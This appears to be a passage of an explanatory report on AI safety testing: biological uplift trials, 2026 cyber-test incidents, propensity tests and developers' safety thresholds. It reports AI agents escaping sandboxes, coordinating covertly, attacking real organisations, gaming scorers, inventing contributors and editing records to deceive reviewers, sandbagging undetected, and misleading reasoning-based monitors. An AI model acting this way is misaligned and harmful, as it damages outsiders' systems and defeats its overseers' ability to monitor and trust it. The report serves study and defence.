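Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) reports a trial of a longer task. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps.

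On average, the control group scored 25 per cent, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic calculated uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. In its threat analysis, it had set the acceptable limit at 2.8 and the level that would create significant additional risk at 5.

Although Opus 4 was under the lower limit, Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out dangerous uplift and released it with the stricter safeguards of its ASL-3 safety level. The caution was justified because the groups were small. Anthropic gives a spread of 13 points either side of the average for both the control and Opus 4 groups. If those figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are standard errors or confidence intervals, the interval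 for the ratio is wider.

The upper threshold made little sense for this trial because no result could have reached it. The control group scored 25 per cent, so even perfect plans from everyone else would have produced a ratio of only four. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, although an average score of 80 per cent would have been possible.

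The score of 63 per cent and the ratio of 2.53 describe the quality of the plans, not how likely they were to work. The graders gave partial credit, but a plan can get most steps right and still fail because of one mistake, and every participant made critical errors.

Anthropic acknowledges that written trials are much weaker evidence than real projects, which also depend on practical skill, access to materials and persistence. It was unsure how the measured uplift would translate into the real world. Few companies had published anything comparable. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a table by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, covers seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI published its novice quizzes with ChatGPT agent the same month.

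### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help people do hands-on laboratory work. The study had 153 participants, nearly all with little laboratory experience, while earlier public studies of such work had at most ten. Active Site ran the study, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, calls it the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind.

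The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use such models.

The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but as separate exercises with harmless materials. Participants received goals without instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

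Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Those who dropped out counted as failures.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| **Growing cells (core)** | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| **Assembling DNA (core)** | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
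| **Producing a harmless virus (core)** | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| **Measuring liquids accurately** | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| **Measuring RNA** | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Every interval includes 1, the value that would mean the models made no difference. The best evidence of a benefit comes from the cell-growing task, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 per cent of the model group and 62.5 per cent of the internet group completed this task, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely.

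The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, more of the model group than of the other group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not independent: anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, using a statistical model of people's progress, the researchers estimated the probability that the AI models helped at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

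### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without. The true success rate could be from about 2 to 13 per cent with models and from about 3 to 14 per cent without. If four more people in the model group had succeeded, the ratio of the model group's success rate to the other group's would have doubled from 0.79 to 1.58.

Hong and colleagues expected many more successes when they chose the size of the trial. They assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would finish. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and it would have missed a tripling about a quarter of the time. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help.

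The trial is better evidence against a very large benefit. The model group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. This interval excludes the 21.6-point gain on which the team had based its plans and the 15-point gain that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted. According to METR, one of whose staff helped lead the trial, the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. A smaller gain could still matter. If 1,000 people attempted the same work, a five-point gain would mean 50 more successes.

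Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which calculates how probable each size of effect is, given the data and some starting assumptions. This let them use 765 results, one for each person on each task, instead of nine successes. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit was 85.5 per cent.

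This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, and it makes a tripling of success on a typical task unlikely. However, the team chose this analysis after the trial, and it assumes that the effect on one task helps predict the effect on others, although the observed ratios ranged from 0.85 to 1.58. It also estimates the effect on individual tasks, while someone building a virus would have to complete them all.

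The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, since Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified the DNA work. But a real attacker could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks. The participants were also unusually able for novices. Most were undergraduates, half were from biological fields, and those who took a reasoning test scored about one standard deviation above the norm. METR points out that the trial directly addressed only novices doing laboratory work, and wants researchers to start designing trials of whether models help teams of experts create new threats. Such trials would be much more difficult, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

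### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

A more knowledgeable model might not help novices much if they failed because they lacked practical skill. But if they failed because the models gave them bad advice, the weak result could change as soon as the advice improves.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because people learn manual techniques more easily by watching them. But more than half of the internet group grew cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it depends on practical skill.

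The models' mistakes seem to have mattered more in DNA assembly, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. The model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) also found frequent incorrect advice in the participants' conversations with the models, which they analysed in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND study. They concluded that a lack of practical skill was not the only barrier.

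Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. METR warns that such a trial measures the model's ability and the user's skill together, so it could underestimate what people will achieve with more practice or better tools. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not be enough.

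### Whether the result holds for 2026 models

Most of the trial used models that are now well out of date. GPT-5 became available to participants only on 7 August, about two weeks before the end. Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate the change since then by comparing a mid-2025 model, which recommends the wrong DNA fragments and method, with a 2026 model, which recommends the right ones. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the estimate of 1.42 may be too low for today's models.

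Newer tests do not settle the question. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a written virology trial from 2026. Participants' plans still averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos, a clear improvement on 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The participants were also PhD-level biologists rather than novices.

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked AI agents what to do next in each case. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 40 per cent of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. However, the decisions were in drug discovery and genomics, and a model might do better at guiding a novice through an established procedure.

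Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models. The main obstacle, according to METR, is a shortage of people who can run one, rather than cost. The first, in 2025, took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading question sets, and adding another model is cheap once researchers have recruited the participants.

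Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and they launched four leading models while the trial was running. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from releases, which would help researchers judge how well quicker tests predict real uplift. If a trial revealed a danger, a developer could strengthen the safeguards on a model it still controlled, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. METR also wants developers to have safeguards ready before a trial proves they are needed, as OpenAI did when it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk.

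## Capability tests that reached real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models in cyber tests had acted against real organisations without being told to. The laboratory trial of 2025 could use a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one, but a cyber test has no such substitute because the model has to break into a computer. Only the design of the test ensures that the computer belongs to the testers.

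### OpenAI's July evaluation

OpenAI runs cyber evaluations to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need. ExploitGym, the evaluation that went wrong, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a flag, a secret string that proves the attack worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with reduced safeguards in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and were supposed to have no internet access or contact with one another. However, the sandboxes shared an internal OpenAI service for installing software packages, and that service could reach the internet.

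The agents used it to communicate with each other and to escape. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets. Two of the investigators work at METR and one at Redwood Research. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could redact non-public information from their report.

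Most of the agents on the board were stuck. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would check their method. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online, although it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer.

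The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent got the flag, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results. An agent could presumably have passed by submitting a flag it got by cheating, which would make ExploitGym, as OpenAI ran it, a poor measure of capability as well as an unsafe test.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop. An agent in a training run left a message on the package service on 12 May, and later that month one team noticed messages and forbidden internet use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the package service down. The security team rebuilt it without understanding what the message board was for, OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations,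 and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data were not affected. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own test four days later and made its role public on 21 July.

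### Anthropic's misconfigured exercises

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Anthropic runs before releases and that the same outside partner had built. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They also failed to say which systems the model was allowed to attack. In each case something else went wrong too:

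| Model | Problem in the exercise | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs** | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | The model downloaded the company's user records and deleted some data |
| **Internal research model** | The target machine shut itself down after 24 hours | The model broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
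| **Claude Mythos 5** | Login details inside the exercise worked on the real internet | The model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and entered a security company's database |
| **Early version of Claude Opus 4.6** | The model disabled its own target by accident, and the command for giving up did not work | The model took control of a stranger's system and read one person's private information |

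Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. The public repository removed the package within an hour. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for further cases and found none as serious.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because two of the models had written in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. By September, it considered this too generous. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic is least worried about the early Opus 4.6, because it tried to give up eight times.

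OpenAI (2026) described a very similar failure in tests run by Irregular. A fictional target shared its name with a real domain, the testing environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and a model broke into the real website. Irregular has reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs, and wanted agents to be able to download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The agents were supposed to attack only the simulated networks, but nobody had told them what they could and could not do on the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the range within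 the rules.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to support the change and, when somebody challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The project's maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

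Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, and Sol in one of its 35. These are not reliable rates, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and later agents found and used them. Sol also used access that another developer's agent had left in public view.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI warned GitHub and contacted the others affected before publishing its account in early August.

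### Why such tests are hard to contain

Designers learn the most from a capability test when the setting is realistic, the model is strong and the safeguards are off. Each of these conditions also makes an escape more harmful. An internet connection gives an agent access to tools, but also to other people's systems, which it could attack. A stronger model can find more ways to escape and do more damage afterward, and a model without safeguards has one less barrier to stop it.

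Turning the safeguards back on would not solve the problem. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, but they would also have blocked the exercises, because they reacted to the instructions before the model had done anything.

Hard tasks and long runs add to the danger, because a bigger computing budget gives a stuck agent more time to look for something else to attack. Testers still need tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and AISI has shown that finding that limit takes large computing budgets. Many of the agents that strayed had tasks that were impossible or that they believed were impossible, and Anthropic's runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. At OpenAI, most of the agents that drove the incident were those that used the most reasoning.

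Anthropic tested one remedy that makes a test only slightly less realistic. It replayed the internal research model's run with an added instruction that the model could end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. Reminding a model of the rules was less reliable. When Mythos 5 was told to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run had more than 1,800 actions, so a warning at the start would probably have had little effect.

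### What the testers changed

AISI stopped granting internet access by default and now requires evaluators to justify it. It began building finer network controls into its ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test. It also now checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. AISI published an update on its new security measures on 1 October. According to Mathur, the Zero Energy runs had no internet access, so a misconfiguration that gave the models more access than AISI had intended exposed only simulated machines.

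OpenAI promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the company introduced stricter isolation for Astra and monitors sessions in which the model uses tools. OpenAI also promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access and the conditions for stopping a run.

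Anthropic introduced monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

A monitor that relies on what the model writes can be misled by it. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning but kept the rest of the record, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. OpenAI, which is investing heavily in monitoring its models' reasoning, may face the same problem.

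### A test of what a model does unasked

The incidents raised the question of how often a model will do something like this when nobody asks it to, which propensity tests measure and capability tests do not. AISI already had one such measure, the rate at which models cheat in its cyber tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent.

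On 28 September AISI published the results of a more elaborate test, which drew on earlier incidents. It gave models a security exercise in a closed simulation, with their cyber classifiers off, to see whether they would attack software outside the exercise. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that GPT-6 Astra, after reading a summary of earlier failed attempts, proposed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target trusts. The model chose a third party's software and wrote malicious code for it. It then invented contributors, who made harmless changes and posted supportive comments until the simulated reviewer accepted the code.

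Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

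None of the three kinds of red teaming covers AISI's simulation, because each assumes a person with a harmful purpose, even if only a future user whom the model might help. In the simulation, the user wanted a legitimate exercise and the model chose the harmful act. AISI lists the simulation under its red team's work, which makes sense only if the model itself can count as the adversary. OpenAI now treats unauthorised action by the model, alongside misuse by people, as a route to severe cyber harm.

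Capability tests rely on elicitation, which would spoil the result of a propensity test. Propensity testers need to know how often the behaviour occurs in situations like those in which the model will be used, and a single case is weak evidence of that frequency.

AISI's percentages count completed attacks, so they reflect skill as well as propensity. If Sol had tried as often as Astra but written worse code or less convincing messages, it would still have scored lower. The rates also depend on how easily the simulated reviewer was fooled. In July, a real maintainer had refused Mythos 5's code. These factors may partly explain why OpenAI's own tests found the opposite order, with Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Those tests also covered a wider range of situations than AISI's scenario.

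Anthropic's tests provide good evidence that the choice of scenario matters. Anthropic built one simulation of a capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution, and others in which a model could finish ordinary technical work only by going outside its sandbox. Another model ran the tests and adjusted the situation to draw out bad behaviour.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
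|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 21% | 56% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 27% | 70% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 22% | 48% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 39% | 35% |
| **Claude Mythos 5** | 82% | 59% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 12% | 26% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 31% | 15% |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** | 33% | 0% |

A single number per model would not summarise these results fairly. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but caused serious simulated harm in a third of the hacking runs. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to attempt an escape, although Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in the company's own figures. In a third scenario, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, none of these models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38 per cent of runs.

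### When a model recognises the test

AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra result. A model that notices signs of a simulation may behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The measured rate could therefore be too low or too high.

Anthropic's results point to the second danger. Whenever a model did severe harm in the hacking exercise, it treated something around it as fake in its reasoning. In 76 per cent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as fake. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but decided the people were bots or actors. Since the model was right that it was in a simulation, a sceptic could say the test measured only how it behaves when nothing is at stake.

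The real incidents weaken that objection. Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation while it was publishing malicious code on the real internet. If a model attacks outsiders whenever it thinks they are fake, and it can mistake real outsiders for fake ones, then its behaviour in simulations matters. Anthropic suspects that training encourages this mistake, because so many training environments are simulations.

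A model's statements about its surroundings may also have little effect on its actions. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. The model then said that its target might be real in more of the replays, up from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live public machine stopped it from using that route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

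When Anthropic inserted a statement into the internal research model's reasoning that the environment was real, the model backed off in every replay. It did not back off in any replay where the inserted statement described the environment as simulated. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission, so further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A note that access was prohibited stopped it completely. No single correction for test recognition would therefore work for every model.

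Testers can't always tell whether a model has recognised a test. They usually read its reasoning, but OpenAI found that Astra has become better at controlling what appears there, according to Campus Technology. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found only weak signs of doubts that the model had not written down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider it alongside evidence of test awareness.

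For now, 29.2 per cent is a poor estimate of how often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary use. AISI says only that it is "possible" the model would attempt this outside a simulation. Comparing models in the same scenario is safer, but differences in how often they conclude that they are in a simulation can distort the comparison. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, which partly explains why they did better. They were also less likely to do severe harm when they did reach it, so at least some of the improvement seems real.

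Scenarios copied from past incidents also leave out failures that have not happened yet. Before the summer, Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. AISI calls the search for failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

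## How test results set safety levels at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies set out in advance what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, and they use test results to decide when those plans take effect. Capability tests place a model at a level, which determines the safeguards the company must have. Adversarial tests check whether people can get past those safeguards. Adversarial simulation checks the security around the model and its weights.

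METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares several developers' policies. Shared elements include set times for testing, testing that elicits a model's full capabilities, and a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the company can contain it.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company writes separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reads both before recommending whether to release the model. A model with a high capability level can therefore be released if its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI hires outside red teams to simulate attacks. Their task, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, is to try to "bypass all of our defenses by working end-to-end".

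### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks of a High model before releasing it. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must do this during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

ITPro reported in December 2025 that OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity if it can "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or give meaningful help with "complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. GPT-5 had scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag test, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent a few months later. OpenAI expected scores to keep rising, so it began to plan for every new model as if it would be High. In February 2026, it treated a released model,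 the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for the first time, as a precaution.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working zero-day exploits for them. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal. The evidence at that point was expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, for which OpenAI published no scores.

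The announcement had immediate effects because the rules for Critical models cover development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, during which the company red-teamed and hardened its research environments. OpenAI also slowed down because of the attack on Hugging Face, so the Astra results alone might not have led to the pause.

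By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to declare Astra Critical. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and during the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

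Tests on known flaws are weak evidence of an ability to find unknown ones, so the expert-led assessments deserve more weight. In those assessments, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, so OpenAI was relying partly on judgement. Astra later solved Zero Energy, which gives that judgement some support.

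OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were adequate. In its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not be enough, so OpenAI also uses classifiers, detects misuse, and makes the model more cautious with accounts the company considers risky.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber capabilities, and OpenAI planned to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The published capability scores are for the version with Daybreak Blue access, so they overstate what an ordinary user could get from the default product.

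### How OpenAI classed GPT-6.2

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. It classed both as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also its first public release classed as High for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI systems.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives results from an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in V8 and Chrome. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5 per cent of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5 per cent and the original GPT-6 Astra in 31.5 per cent. Sol costs a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and overtook it within about eleven weeks. In Irregular's tests, the models found unknown flaws in widely used systems but did not solve the 15 hardest challenges, which had fully protected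 targets.

Those failures do not rule out a Critical rating, because the definition does not require success against every target. They do show that the level covers a wide range of ability. OpenAI has no level above Critical, and thezvi suggests in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it may need one. Without one, a further large gain in hacking ability would trigger no new requirement, although OpenAI could still choose to strengthen its safeguards.

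PYMNTS objected to the release in *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. It pointed out that OpenAI had restricted its most capable cyber model to approved security teams because the risk was too high, then put models with comparable capabilities on open sale two weeks later. It concluded that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as defenders.

This conclusion confuses the model's capability with the product's. Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky requests so much that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Jailbreaks are still a concern for banks, because early versions of GPT-6.2 resisted them less well than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had to adjust what the models refuse.

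### Anthropic's levels for biology and chemistry

Anthropic originally organised its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of protections that a model needs once it reaches a certain capability. In May 2025 the company applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but after the planning trial and other tests it could not rule out that the model could give dangerous help with weapons. The protections included filters aimed at weapons requests and stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

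In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports and published plans for safety work. For biology and chemistry it now uses two capability thresholds:

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapon** | A known kind of chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | A new kind, with the potential to do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
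| **Whom the model helps** | People with a basic technical education | More capable attackers, such as a team with some money and expert support |
| **Anthropic's finding for Claude Opus 5.5** | Reached | Not reached |

A model can therefore give significant uplift and remain below CB-2. For example, a model might find relevant papers, correct mistakes and save six months of work for trained biologists who want to reproduce a dangerous agent that other scientists have already described. That is a great deal of help, but the weapon would be no worse than the one already described, and the model may be of little use for designing a new one. A model can also give real help that falls well short of a workable plan, as happened in the virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview.

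It is harder to show that a model has not reached CB-2 than to show that it has reached CB-1, because trials of expert work on new threats are much harder to run than trials with novices.

### Ruling a capability in or out

A company rules a capability in when it has good evidence that the model can do the dangerous task, and rules it out when it has good evidence that the model cannot. For many models, it has good evidence of neither. On 7 August, OpenAI had neither ruled in nor ruled out Critical cyber capability for Astra, and it ruled it in 25 days later. The same kind of uncertainty led to Anthropic's precautionary decision about Opus 4 and OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent.

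Companies that publish only a level can hide this difference. "High" may mean that testers saw the model do something dangerous, or that their tests were too weak to rule it out. The same safeguards may apply in both cases, but only the first finding shows that the model can do it. A policymaker will overestimate the danger if they read a precautionary label as proof, and may underestimate it if they dismiss the label because the danger is unproven.

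Ruling out a capability is harder than confirming one, partly because testers need a reason to believe the model was trying. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was able to underperform on purpose without being detected when testers pushed it to evade their monitors.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 High for biology, below Critical. thezvi reports that OpenAI found little progress since GPT-6 Astra in its own tests, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. Two leading experts thought GPT-6.2 Astra was weak overall at coming up with threats. thezvi suspects that the model recognized the tests and held back, but the results may also differ because the testers used different tasks. Outside results that disagree this much are weak grounds for ruling out a capability.

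### Why warning levels need a margin

Google DeepMind uses two thresholds because a company that waits until a test shows the danger itself will act too late. A critical capability level is the point at which a model could cause severe harm without suitable safeguards. An alert threshold is a lower mark on an early-warning test. If a model passes it, Google considers that the critical level may be close, tests more often and speeds up its work on safeguards. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity, although Google judged that it had not reached the critical level.

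The margin has to cover several things at once. Models improve between tests, and building safeguards takes time. Users may also find better tools and prompts after the testers have finished. If scores rise steadily, a company could set the alert score *A* with a simple formula:

*A* = *D* − *g*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) − *e*

Here *D* is the score at which the danger begins, *g* is the monthly rise in scores, *t*₁ is the number of months between tests, *t*₂ is the number of months needed to prepare safeguards, and *e* is the number of points better elicitation could add. In an invented example, danger begins at 70 points, scores rise by four points a month, the company tests every three months and needs two months to prepare, and better elicitation could add eight points. The alert should then go off at 70 − 20 − 8 = 42. Setting it at 65 would leave a margin of only five points instead of the 28 needed.

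Real progress can be much less steady. The jump from 27 to 76 per cent on OpenAI's capture-the-flag test would have taken a model from well below this alert to beyond the danger point between one release and the next. When capabilities can jump like this, a company may have to prepare for every new model as if it were already dangerous, as OpenAI did in December 2025. According to thezvi, OpenAI has also begun to prepare for Critical biological capability by developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards.

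A wide margin also means that the safeguards will block some legitimate work on models that would have been harmless without them. If every model sets off the alarm, the alarm no longer helps anyone decide which model needs urgent attention. In biology, the score *D* is also a guess, because nobody knows what result on a written test corresponds to a person who can make a weapon. A margin only protects a company against errors as large as it anticipated, and it cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

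### When alignment tests stopped a release

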